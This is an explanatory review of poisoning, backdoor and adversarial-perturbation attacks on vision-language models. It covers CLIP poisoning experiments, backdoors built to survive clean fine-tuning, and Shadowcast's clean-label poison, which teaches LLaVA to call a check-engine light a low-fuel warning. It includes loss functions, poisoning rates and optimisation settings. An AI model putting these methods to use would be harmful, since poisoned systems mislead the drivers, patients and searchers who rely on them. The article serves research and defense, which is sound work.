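# Data manipulation attacks on vision-language models: poisoning, adversarial perturbation and their detection

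## How vision-language models learn and where their data can be altered

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that processes images and text together. People use VLMs to search photographs by description, caption pictures, and ask questions about a medical scan or a street scene. An attacker can try to make a VLM err by altering its training data, which is called data poisoning, or by altering the inputs it receives in use. One way to alter an input is to add an adversarial perturbation, a small computed change that alters the model's output. Cruder methods include putting misleading words in a picture or sticking a printed patch on an object.

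Poisoning and adversarial perturbation are both older than VLMs. By 2004 spammers were adding harmless words to their messages to get past learned filters. In 2012 Battista Biggio and colleagues computed training examples that reduced the accuracy of a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary between two classes depends on a few of its training points. The following year Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too faint for a person to notice could make a deep neural network mislabel a photograph, and they named the altered images adversarial examples.

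### Models that match images with captions

CLIP-type models are named after CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. They have an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers. Training pushes the embedding of an image towards that of its caption. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the training task, in which the model receives a batch of N image-caption pairs and must identify the N real pairings among the N × N possible ones.

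Let $u_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ that of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1. Their product $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. A number $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The contrastive loss for the batch is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

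The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image $i$, and the second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption $i$. Take three pairs, a temperature of 0.1, and these similarities:

| | "a dog" | "a bus" | "a cake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog picture | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| bus picture | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| cake picture | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Dividing the dog picture's row by the temperature, 0.1, gives 3, 1 and 2, whose exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 7.4. The right caption gets a probability of 20.1/30.2, or 67%, and contributes −log 0.67 = 0.41 to the loss. The bus and cake rows contribute 0.07 and 0.17, for an average of 0.21. The same calculation on the columns gives 0.17, 0.09 and 0.35, for an average of 0.20. The loss is the mean of the two averages, about 0.21. In CLIP's actual training, the temperature started at 0.07 and each batch held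 32,768 pairs, so the table had over a billion cells.

Suppose an attacker swapped the captions of the dog and cake pictures before training. The nine similarities stay the same, but the "correct" cells for those pictures are now the ones holding 0.2 and 0.0, so the loss rises to 1.54. Training lowers the loss by adjusting each cell in proportion to the gap between the model's probability and the target probability set by the data. The loss has no term for whether a caption is true, so in the dog picture's row, training applies an upward push of 0.76 to "a cake" and a downward push of 0.67 to "a dog".

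SigLIP, a later family of CLIP-type models, does not make captions compete with each other. Its loss, which *No Filter* (2024) describes, treats each image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question. The label is +1 if the image and caption occurred together in the data, even if the caption is false, and −1 otherwise.

Once trained, a CLIP-type model can sort pictures into classes without labelled examples of them. The user writes out the class names, the text encoder embeds them, and the model picks the class whose embedding is nearest to the image's. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, without using its 1.28 million labelled training pictures. To make the model misclassify a picture, an attacker only has to move the picture's embedding closer to a wrong class name than to the right one.

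### Models that answer in text

A generative VLM replies in free text. It usually joins an image encoder, often the one from a CLIP-type model, to a language model by means of a projector, which converts the encoder's output into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, presented LLaVA, an open model that many attack studies take as their victim. For an image $X$ the encoder $g$ gives features $Z = g(X)$, a matrix $W$ turns these into $H = WZ$, and the language model reads $H$ along with the question $q$. Training raises the probability of a reference answer $a$, one word-piece at a time:

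$$p(a \mid X, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(a_i \mid H, q, a_{<i})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights being trained. LLaVA's training first adjusted only the matrix $W$, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. Visual instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on images paired with questions and answers, then updated both $W$ and the language model on 158,000 samples. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote those samples from human-written captions and object coordinates. Because it had no access to the images, a false caption could have passed into the answers. According to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024), LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small multilayer network and added question-answering data from academic datasets.

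LLaVA's image encoder stayed frozen throughout training, so poisoned tuning data could change only the projector and the language model. But the finished model contains an exact copy of a public encoder, which anyone can use to compute adversarial perturbations. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) list thirteen common victim models in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, and nine of them use one of two encoders. A weakness in either encoder could therefore affect several products at once.

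Newer recipes differ in whether they freeze the vision encoder. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, still treats freezing as common practice, and the recipe in *LoopVL* (2026) keeps the encoder frozen through both alignment and mid-training. Qwen2.5-VL, by contrast, starts from an encoder trained in the CLIP manner and then trains every part, according to the summary in *A failure of Imagination* (2026). The recipe in *GroundAnything* (2026) also trains every part, but starts with the projector alone, and uses more than 700 billion tokens in total. In experiments in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), an encoder trained from scratch together with the language model did as well as a pretrained one, though most models still use pretrained encoders. With such joint training, the attacker would no longer have a public copy of the encoder to work from. But poison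 in the joint training data could reach the encoder, so results on LLaVA need retesting before anyone applies them to these models.

### Where data enter, and who can touch them

Web pretraining uses the most data, with the least inspection. For CLIP, Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million pairs by searching public web sources for text containing any of 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. The dataset behind *SigLIP 2* (2025) holds 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts, the descriptions that web pages attach to pictures, in 109 languages. Its developers filtered it to reduce bias, not to find poisoned data. Many web captions don't describe their pictures even when nobody has tampered with them, so a mismatch is not a sign of an attack. In YFCC100M, a public set of 100 million photographs, many titles are camera filenames, and only 15 million photographs remained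 after filtering for natural English text.

The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker controls, can be misleading in a dataset this large. Two hundred false pairs are 0.00005% of CLIP's data. If they all concern one subject whose query reached the 20,000-pair limit, they are 1% of that query's pairs, and the share could be much larger for an obscure subject.

Visual instruction tuning uses smaller datasets than pretraining, so an attacker needs fewer examples to reach a given poisoning rate. For LLaVA's instruction-tuning set, a rate of 1% is 1,580 examples. However, the attacker has to get them into a dataset that the developer has chosen, which is harder than publishing a web page.

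Many systems also retrieve documents or pictures from a store and give them to the model along with the question. Someone who plants a file in the store can change the answers without altering the training. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the US standards institute NIST counts crafted samples in "training or inference data" as poisoning. Reserving the word for training data is clearer, because deleting a planted file ends its effect, but deleting poisoned training data does not repair a model already trained on it.

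Finally, an attacker can alter the user's input. The attacker may be someone other than the user, such as a stranger who posted the picture that the user uploads or put up the sign that a car's camera picks up.

A poisoner alters only the training data. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) separates attackers who can only add examples from those who can also modify existing ones; on the web, adding is easier. Dirty-label poison pairs an image with text that does not match it, like the swapped captions above. In clean-label poison, the text fits the visible image. *SoK: Security and Privacy Risks of Healthcare AI* (2024) describes this as a constraint on the attacker, who cannot choose the labels, but it also helps the attacker because a person checking the pair sees nothing wrong.

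To use a backdoor, an attacker first plants it, usually by poisoning the training data, so that the model misbehaves only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. The attacker then presents the trigger when the model is in use. An adversarial perturbation changes only the input. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) makes the same distinction, using "causative" for attacks that affect training data and "exploratory" for attacks confined to test data.

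### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack seeks one particular wrong output. An untargeted attack settles for any. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals*, write both as optimisation problems. With $M$ for the model, $x$ for the image, $t$ for the text, $y$ for the right output, $y^*$ for the one the attacker wants and $\delta$ for the change to the image, and leaving aside changes to the text, the targeted attack is

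$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(M(x+\delta,\,t),\,y^{*}\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

and the untargeted one is

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(M(x+\delta,\,t),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel of brightness 120 can range from 112 to 128. Attackers usually search for a perturbation using projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps and brings it back within the budget after each one. This method suits pixels better than words because pixel values can change by tiny amounts. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) calls the image input a weak link for this reason.

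A backdoor has to keep two losses low together:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(M(x+\delta,\,t),\,y^{*}\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x,\,t),\,y\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the trigger, and the second term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the model's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent. The poisoner only supplies examples, and the developer's own training run does the minimising that sets the model's weights. Dai and colleagues expect backdoors to become much less feasible as models grow. Evidence from text-only models suggests otherwise. In 2025, researchers at the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute installed a backdoor with 250 documents at every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They left open whether the backdoor would survive realistic later training.

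Attackers also differ in what they know about the model, and Ye and colleagues define three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the weights, the architecture and the gradients, which show whether each small change would raise or lower the loss. A grey-box attacker knows the architecture and can observe inputs and outputs, while a black-box attacker can observe only inputs and outputs. Liu, Yang and colleagues use "grey-box" for a stronger attacker who also has the gradients of the image encoder, which is the realistic case for a model built on a frozen public encoder. This attacker can manipulate the image's embedding directly, without using the language model. Two "grey-box" results may therefore assume different levels of access.

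Dai and colleagues explain that black-box attackers can either query the model repeatedly, adjusting the input after each reply, or compute the attack on a surrogate model they can inspect and hope that it transfers to the target. An attacker who poisons web data may need neither method, because the poison can be in place before anyone has built the model.

### How researchers keep score

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. Dai and colleagues found that papers count success differently. One study may require particular derogatory words in the output, while another accepts harmful text without them. ASR also needs a baseline. The *BackdoorVLM* tests include an unpoisoned model, which had a 35.6% success rate for jailbreaks (outputs that a model's safety training should prevent) with no trigger. Its rate for the other four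 backdoor goals was zero. If a jailbreak backdoor had an ASR of 60%, more than half of that figure would therefore reflect the model's existing vulnerability to jailbreaks rather than the backdoor.

Researchers measure accuracy on clean data alongside attack success rate (ASR), because a poisoned model that fails at everything gets noticed. *BackdoorVLM* therefore reports captioning and question-answering scores beside ASR with and without the trigger. Defenders also need to measure clean accuracy, because a defence that ruins ordinary answers is of little use.

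Detectors give each example a suspicion score, and the defender picks a threshold above which to raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that set off the alarm, and the true-positive rate is the share of manipulated examples that do. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a random manipulated example scores higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUC can still be useless if false alarms must be rare. If 1% of clean examples score above every manipulated example and the other 99% score below, the AUC is 0.99, yet no threshold catches any manipulated examples while keeping the false-positive rate under 1%.

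How many false alarms a defender can tolerate depends on whether the detector screens training data or inputs to a deployed model. Suppose that 4,000 of 400 million training pairs are poisoned, and that a detector catches 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 3,800 poisoned pairs and about four million clean ones, so only about one flagged pair in a thousand is poisoned. A developer might be willing to discard every flagged pair and lose 1% of the data, but would then have to ask whether the remaining 200 poisoned pairs are enough for the attack to succeed. The same false-positive rate would be much harder to accept in a hospital system, which would reject one clean scan in a hundred.

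### How surveys sort the attacks

Liu, Yang and colleagues divide attacks into four classes: adversarial attacks, jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions slipped into the input), and poisoning with backdoors. The scheme is useful but mixes aims with methods, since an attacker can use poisoning to achieve a jailbreak. Ye and colleagues group attacks by whether they occur during training or inference, which helps a defender see when to act.

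The survey by Dai and colleagues classifies attacks by method and, separately, by the attacker's goal. This is useful because one altered image can serve any of the three goals: jailbreak, camouflage (making the model give wrong outputs) and exploitation (making it waste time and energy, for instance by producing needlessly long output). The methods are visual perturbation, prompts computed from gradients, deceptive prompts in ordinary language, and typography, meaning text placed in an image. Poisoning is not among them. BadVLMDriver, which uses poisoned training data to make a driving model accelerate when a red balloon appears, is therefore listed under visual perturbation, even though its camera input is a photograph of a real balloon. Classifying attacks by what the attacker can alter avoids this problem.

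### What each kind of study can show

Training a model on deliberately poisoned data can show that a given amount of poison is enough to compromise it under that training setup, but not that anyone has poisoned data outside the experiment. Audits of real datasets and released models can provide evidence of such tampering, but only of the kinds they are designed to detect. When researchers have full access to a model, a successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but a failed one may only mean that the search for an attack was poor. Attacks on closed commercial models show whether the weakness carries over to products, but the results apply only to the version tested.

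Tests on whole systems add cameras, distance, web pages and other software, any of which may cause an attack that worked on a file to fail. A trial of a defence is only as good as the attacks in it, so a good trial includes an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. A proof that a defence works covers every attack within the proof's assumptions, including ones nobody has tried, but does not cover attacks outside them.

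## Training CLIP-type models on poisoned web data

How dangerous poisoned web data are to CLIP-type models depends on how few false image-caption pairs an attacker needs. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, measured this by poisoning two web datasets and training models on them from scratch. The datasets were Conceptual Captions, with 3 million pairs, and a subset of YFCC100M with 15 million.

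### One picture with many false captions

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular picture. Suppose it shows a dog and the attacker wants the label "basketball". The attacker adds the picture to the training data several times, each time with a different caption about basketball. If $x'$ is the picture and $C$ the set of captions, the poison is

$$P = \{(x', c) : c \in C\}$$

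Carlini and Terzis found captions by searching the training data for the class name. A few fit poorly, such as one about a basketball hoop on the side of a house, but most were good enough. They also considered using the 80 templates, such as "a photo of a basketball", that CLIP uses to turn class names into text. That version assumes the attacker knows how the victim will phrase the classes.

The captions need to vary because contrastive training can reduce the loss on a false pair by moving either the picture's embedding towards the caption's or the caption's towards the picture's, and only the first helps this attacker. If all the copies had the same caption, the text encoder might just move that caption's embedding and leave the embedding of "a photo of a basketball" where it was.

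A simplified calculation shows how variety tips the balance. The part of the loss that pulls the picture's embedding $u'$ and the caption embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_K$ together is

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u' \cdot v_k$$

The pull on each caption is $u'/\tau$, while the pull on the picture is $\sum_k v_k/\tau$. Captions about the same subject have similar embeddings, so their pulls on the picture add up. If the mean of ten caption embeddings has length 0.8, the pull on the picture is eight times the pull on any one caption. This calculation ignores the other pairs in the batch and the fact that all captions share one encoder. A caption copied from the training data is also paired with its original picture, which helps keep the caption's embedding from moving. Carlini and Terzis based their argument for varied captions on the form of the loss and did not compare them with a single repeated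 caption.

Each attack used a random picture from the validation set of Conceptual Captions, a target class from the 1,000 in ImageNet, and between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs inserted into the training data. One model could carry several attacks at once, so the experiments needed only 32 models. With three poisoned pairs among 3 million, the models assigned the picture to the target class about 40% of the time. With 15 pairs among 15 million, they did so about 20% of the time. A random guess would succeed 0.1% of the time. The models went through the training data 30 times, which gave them ample opportunity to memorise each poisoned pair.

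### One patch on many pictures

To plant a backdoor, the attacker pastes the same small patch on many different pictures and gives them captions that describe the target class. The patch is the one thing the pictures share, so the model learns to associate it with that class. Carlini and Terzis used a 16 × 16 pixel checkerboard, which covers about 0.5% of a 224 × 224 picture. For this attack, they took captions only from the training data, not from CLIP's templates.

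Each model could hold only one backdoor, so the researchers trained 32 models at each of three poisoning rates, which took nearly 10,000 GPU-hours. At a rate of 0.01%, or 300 pairs in 3 million, the attack success rate was about 50%. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy on clean pictures. The researchers could not explain why some backdoors worked when the model chose among written class names but failed with a separate classifier trained on the image embeddings.

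To test more settings with less computation, the researchers switched to a measure they called the backdoor z-score. It is the difference between the average similarity of patched pictures and that of unpatched pictures, measured in standard deviations. At the 0.01% rate, two patched pictures had a typical similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary pictures, a gap of about five standard deviations. Pictures with similar embeddings usually get the same label, so a high score indicates that the patch is overriding the rest of the picture, but not that the label is the one the attacker wanted.

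Carlini and Terzis trained eight models per setting and found that a 2 × 2 patch did not work, a 4 × 4 patch did, and patches larger than 16 × 16 brought no clear gain. The best placement depended on the number of poisoned pairs. With 75 pairs, a patch always placed in the same corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while random placement gave almost zero. Above roughly 300 pairs, random placement worked much better, and the patch then triggered the backdoor wherever it appeared.

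Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters. At 5 million, the z-score was sometimes 0.3 and sometimes 5.4, and at 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. Dai and colleagues expect the opposite trend, though a model with 30 million parameters is too small to show what happens in current ones.

### Why a replication found 100%

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) repeated the patch attack in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* because they needed poisoned models to test detectors on. They used the same type of image encoder (ResNet-50, a convolutional network), the same patch size, the same batch size of 1,024 and 30 passes through the data. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the attack success rate was 100%, twice the original figure. They call this a successful reproduction and do not discuss the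 difference.

| | 2021 experiment | 2025 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 3 million | 2.3 million |
| Poisoned pairs at 0.01% | 300 | 230 |
| Captions on the poison | web captions that contain the class name | templates that name the class |
| Target class | drawn at random | "banana" |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Attack success rate | about 50% | 100% |

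The captions probably explain much of the gap. Researchers test a backdoor by comparing the patched picture with templates such as "a photo of a banana". The replication trained the model to match patched pictures with sentences of this kind, whereas the 2021 experiment used miscellaneous web captions, so the effect had to carry over to the templates. The number of poisoned pairs cannot explain the gap, since the replication used fewer.

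The choice of target could also matter. Huang and colleagues chose "banana" partly because it appears often in the dataset, which gave the model plenty of genuine examples to learn from. A random ImageNet class may be an obscure dog breed that a small model barely recognises, and a patch can hardly make the model assign images to a class it has not learned. The optimiser may also have contributed. AdamW adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients, and with a learning rate five times higher, the replication's models may have responded more strongly to rare examples. Neither team varied these factors separately, so this ranking of causes is a judgement.

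The two figures also average over different things. Carlini and Terzis averaged over 32 models, perhaps only some of which learned the backdoor. Huang and colleagues report about 100 GPU-hours per attack, roughly the time needed to train one model, so their 100% probably describes a single run. Their targeted poisoning result, also 100% at a rate of 0.01%, calls for the same caution because that attack has only one target picture per model, so 100% means one success. The attack did succeed in all four models for which they report it.

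Huang and colleagues also tested a clean-label backdoor. They put the patch only on pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas, and left the captions unchanged. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on the ResNet-50 model at a poisoning rate of 0.07%. A filter for mismatched captions would detect nothing except the patch. Less conspicuous triggers needed higher poisoning rates. At a rate of 0.1%, a photo filter applied to the whole picture succeeded 79% of the time, and a slight warping of the picture succeeded 84% of the time.

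### Poisoning a pretrained model during fine-tuning

Few organisations train a CLIP-type model from scratch, and many more fine-tune a public one on their own pictures. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) poisoned the data used to fine-tune OpenAI's released CLIP model. In their scenario, an attacker targets an image search engine so that people who search for sheep get pictures of aeroplanes.

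One attack added 125 sheep captions, each paired with an aeroplane picture, to a fine-tuning set built from Flickr30k and PASCAL. The poisoning rate was 0.08%, which implies about 156,000 pairs in all. In the simplest version, every poisoned caption was paired with the same aeroplane picture. After fine-tuning, that picture appeared among the top five results for 93% of sheep queries, up from 3%. In a harder version, the poison used several aeroplane pictures and the test used ones the model had not been trained on. An aeroplane then appeared in the top five for 86% of sheep queries, up from 9%. Ordinary searches worked about as well as before.

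On COCO, another set of captioned photographs, Yang and colleagues tried to make searches for boats return dogs. The poisoning rate was three times higher, at 0.24%, but unseen dog pictures reached the top ten for only 52% of queries, up from 12%. When they tried all pairings of the 20 PASCAL classes, pictures of people were the hardest to promote. People also appear in many pictures with other labels, such as chairs and monitors, and those genuine pairs may have weakened the poison's effect.

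Yang and colleagues also froze one encoder at a time to find out which one the attack depends on. The highest-ranked aeroplane picture had an average rank of 2.2 when both encoders could change, 3.0 when only the image encoder could, 3.5 when only the text encoder could, and 48 when neither could. The attack therefore works almost as well when only one encoder can change. This fits the reasoning about varied captions. The attacker in Carlini and Terzis needs the picture's embedding to move because the victim will compare it with other text, whereas a search attacker only needs sheep captions and aeroplane pictures to end up close together, so either the text or the image embeddings can move.

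The poison was also easy to remove. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned model again on clean pairs from a third dataset. After 50 batches of 128 pairs, the share of sheep queries with an aeroplane in the top ten fell from 94% to 3%. An attacker who cannot control what happens to the model after the poisoned training would want a more durable poison.

### Backdoors built to survive cleaning

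In *BadCLIP*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) designed a backdoor to resist both detection and fine-tuning. They used an existing CLIP model to compute a patch that already moves pictures towards the target class's image and text embeddings, rather than using an arbitrary checkerboard. The poisoned training then has to change the model less, so later clean training has less to undo.

Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *BadCLIP++*, extended the method and offered an explanation of why ordinary backdoors fade. When poison is rare, nearly all the gradients come from clean pairs, and these gradually pull the patched pictures back to where their visible content belongs. To resist this, the attacker computes the patch so that all patched pictures land close together and near genuine pictures of the target class. For $n$ patched pictures with embeddings $\hat v_i$ and mean $\bar v$, and genuine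 target pictures with mean $\bar v^*$, two of the terms that the attacker minimises are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\hat v_i - \bar v\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \max\big(\|\bar v - \bar v^*\|^2 - r,\ 0\big)$$

The constant $r$ sets the threshold for closeness. If the embeddings of patched images lie among those of real banana images, clean training that keeps banana images near the word "banana" also keeps the patched images near it.

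*BadCLIP++* includes a theorem along these lines. Let $d$ be the distance between $\bar v$ and $\bar v^*$, and $m$ the distance between $\bar v^*$ and the mean of pictures from other classes. Let $\kappa$ measure how unevenly changes to the weights move the embeddings, with 1 meaning perfectly evenly. If $m > \kappa d$, the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss do not oppose each other, so a small enough clean training step does not weaken the backdoor, to a first approximation. With $\kappa = 5$, for example, $d$ would have to be less than a fifth of $m$. The theorem covers only small steps that stay close to the poisoned model, so it does not apply when a defender fine-tunes with a high learning rate.

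*BadCLIP++* reached an attack success rate of 99.99% with a poisoning rate of 0.3%, and stayed above 99.9% against nineteen defences. These results don't apply to an attacker who can only post pictures online. The method has an optional stage in which the attacker also controls the training and adds terms that protect the backdoor, which is possible for someone who publishes a poisoned model but not for someone who poisons web data. Even without that stage, the attacker searches the victim's dataset for the pairs best suited to the attack, and selects 1,500 out of 500,000 in the standard setting. The 0.3% rate is also thirty times the 0.01% that worked in the earlier experiments, and would require poisoning 1.2 million of CLIP's 400 million pairs.

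*BadCLIP* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a separate paper with the same short title, planted a backdoor without altering CLIP's weights. It attacked prompt learning, in which a user adapts CLIP by training the text around the class names. The method computes a faint noise trigger and the prompts together, and its success rate was above 99% in most cases across 11 datasets. The preprint, *BadCLIP* (2023), reports that the attack also passed Neural Cleanse, which is unsurprising because that test looks for a suspiciously small patch that makes the model assign any picture to one class, and the trigger is not a patch. The attacker must know the CLIP model's weights and supply the victim's prompts, so this attack belongs with tampered downloads rather than poisoned web data.

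An attacker may not need complex methods. In *Perturb and Recover* (2024), triggers made of simple regular patterns, such as stripes, usually survived CleanCLIP, a defence that fine-tunes a suspect model on clean image-text pairs and heavily altered copies of the images. CleanCLIP largely removed triggers made of random noise. Many tests of defences use noise patches, so they may overstate how well the defences work.

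### Does the count or the rate matter?

A larger training dataset makes poisoning harder if the attack needs a fixed share of the data, because the attacker has to supply more examples, but not if it needs a fixed number. In the 2025 study of text-only models, 250 documents were enough at every model size tested, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

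Carlini and Terzis had run a comparable experiment on image-text pairs four years earlier. They fixed the number of poisoned pairs at 300 or 75 and varied the size of the dataset. The percentages below are the resulting poisoning rates.

| Training pairs | With 300 poisoned pairs | With 75 poisoned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.6%, strong backdoor | 0.15%, strong backdoor |
| 1 million | 0.03%, strong backdoor | 0.0075%, strong backdoor |
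| 2 million | 0.015%, strong backdoor | 0.0038%, weaker |
| 3 million | 0.01%, strong backdoor | 0.0025%, weaker |

With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor stayed equally strong as the dataset grew sixtyfold. Carlini and Terzis concluded that with enough poisoned pairs, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack. But with 75 pairs, growth eventually weakened it. A rule based only on the poisoning rate fits the whole table: the backdoor is strong at 0.0075% and above, and weaker at 0.0038% and below. The runs with 300 pairs never went below 0.01%, so they don't show whether a large enough dataset would weaken that attack too.

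Dilution plausibly weakens the attack because training on clean pairs can undo part of what the model learned from a poisoned one. With 75 poisoned pairs among 50,000 and batches of 1,024, each batch contains one or two poisoned pairs on average. With the same 75 among 3 million, the model trains on about 39 batches between one poisoned pair and the next.

The targeted attacks don't fit either rule well. Going from 3 poisoned pairs in 3 million to 15 in 15 million kept the poisoning rate the same and raised the count fivefold, yet the attacks succeeded half as often. However, the two datasets differ in more than size; for example, YFCC's captions are noisier. Even if each success rate is based on 32 attempts, a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

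Yang and colleagues did the converse, holding the poisoning rate at 0.24% while fine-tuning on all, half or a quarter of COCO. The attack's success did not depend on the size of the dataset. This is consistent with the rate determining success, but also with the number of poisoned pairs mattering, since even the smallest set contained about 355 of them, which may have been plenty. Huang and colleagues also kept the rate fixed for the patch attack, at 0.01%, in their runs on larger datasets, one of them nominally of 12 million pairs. Success stayed at 97% or above, but the number of poisoned pairs grew with the data.

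The two rules imply very different numbers of poisoned pairs for CLIP's 400 million-pair dataset. If 300 pairs are enough regardless of dataset size, one person could publish them in an afternoon. If the backdoor needs a rate of about 0.005%, the attacker has to place 20,000 pairs, perhaps by buying expired domains that the dataset still links to. OpenAI's limit on pairs per query would also force the attacker to spread them over several queries. Training a model on 30 million or more pairs, 300 of them poisoned, would distinguish between the two rules much better than any of these experiments.

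### From test models to production models

The models that researchers trained from scratch on poisoned data were much less accurate than those used in real products. In the replication, models trained on Conceptual Captions classified only about 17% of ImageNet pictures correctly, against 76.2% for OpenAI's best CLIP model. Most of those trained on the larger datasets reached 25% to 30%. Yang and colleagues avoided this weakness by using OpenAI's model, but they poisoned a small fine-tuning set, in which 125 pairs are a much larger share than they would be in web pretraining data.

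It is unclear whether better models would be easier or harder to backdoor. Carlini and Terzis found larger models easier to backdoor, but when Huang and colleagues tested a vision transformer, the type of image encoder that LLaVA uses, most attacks did worse on it. The patch trigger reached 99.8% success, but with a poisoning rate of 0.1%, ten times the rate used for the ResNet-50. The clean-label attack's success fell from 95% to 19% at an unchanged rate, and the warping trigger's from 84% to 12%. The transformer was slightly less accurate than the ResNet-50 on clean pictures, and transformers generally need more data, so the dataset of 2.3 million pairs may have been too small for it to learn the subtler triggers.

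Batch size is another untested difference. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, about one in ten batches of 1,024 pairs contains a poisoned pair, while a batch of 32,768, the size OpenAI used for CLIP, would contain three on average. The contrastive loss treats every other caption in the batch as a mismatch, so with three patched pictures captioned as bananas, it would partly push each picture away from the other two banana captions. This may not stop the attack, since CLIP learns to recognise bananas even though the same thing happens to genuine banana pictures.

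## Fine-tuning generative models on poison that looks correctly labelled

Developers choose the tuning set for a generative VLM, and it is often small enough for someone to look through, so they might notice a dog captioned as a basketball. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces poison for visual instruction tuning in which every text accurately describes its picture. The pictures carry no visible mark, and the attacker needs no trigger later. After training, the model gives wrong answers about ordinary photographs that users upload.

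### How honest captions teach a false answer

In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, the attacker wants the model to answer that the car is low on fuel when a driver uploads a photograph of a check-engine light. They collected about 200 pictures each of check-engine and low-fuel lights from Google's image search, and another 200 of check-engine lights for testing.

The attacker generates the texts first. LLaVA-1.5 describes a picture of a low-fuel light, and GPT-3.5-turbo rewrites the description so that it mentions "low fuel light". Without the rewriting, a caption might accurately describe only a dashboard with a gauge, and teach the model nothing about fuel.

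Next, the attacker pairs each low-fuel picture $x_d$ with a random engine-light picture $x_o$, and searches for a picture $x_p$ that looks like the first but has the embedding of the second. With $g$ for the image encoder, the objective is

$$\min_{x_p}\ \|g(x_p)-g(x_o)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } \|x_p-x_d\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Xu and colleagues set the budget $\epsilon$ to 8/255 and ran PGD for 2,000 steps, which took 86 seconds per picture on one graphics card. The finished poison pairs $x_p$ with the text about low fuel, so a person checking it sees a low-fuel light with a correct description.

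The rest of the VLM never receives the pixels, only the encoder's output. If the match were perfect, then for any question $q$, any answer $t$ and any weights $\theta$ in the projector and language model,

$$g(x_p)=g(x_o)\ \Rightarrow\ p_\theta(t \mid x_p, q)=p_\theta(t \mid x_o, q)$$

Training that raises the probability of "low fuel" for $x_p$ would raise it by the same amount for the engine light. The pair therefore acts on the language model as dirty-label poison, an engine light with a caption about fuel, even though it looks like clean-label poison to a person. Real matches are only approximate, and the attack also has to work on images of engine lights that the attacker never used.

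The argument depends on $g$ staying the same during training, which holds here because LLaVA-1.5's standard recipe freezes the encoder. Grey-box access to the encoder is therefore enough for the attacker.

### How much poison it took

Xu and colleagues added between 5 and 200 poisoned pairs to a clean training set of 3,500 detailed picture descriptions. They then trained LLaVA-1.5 for one epoch with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the language model's own weights. They counted an attack as successful if the answer named the attacker's concept but not the true one. The second label task was to make the model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden.

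With 30 poisoned pairs, under 1% of the data, the attack success rate was above 60%. With more than 50 pairs (1.4% of the data), it was above 95% for the politicians and above 80% for the warning lights. Scores on two standard question-answering tests barely changed. The attack also worked on MiniGPT-v2, another open VLM, where 50 pairs gave a success rate above 50%.

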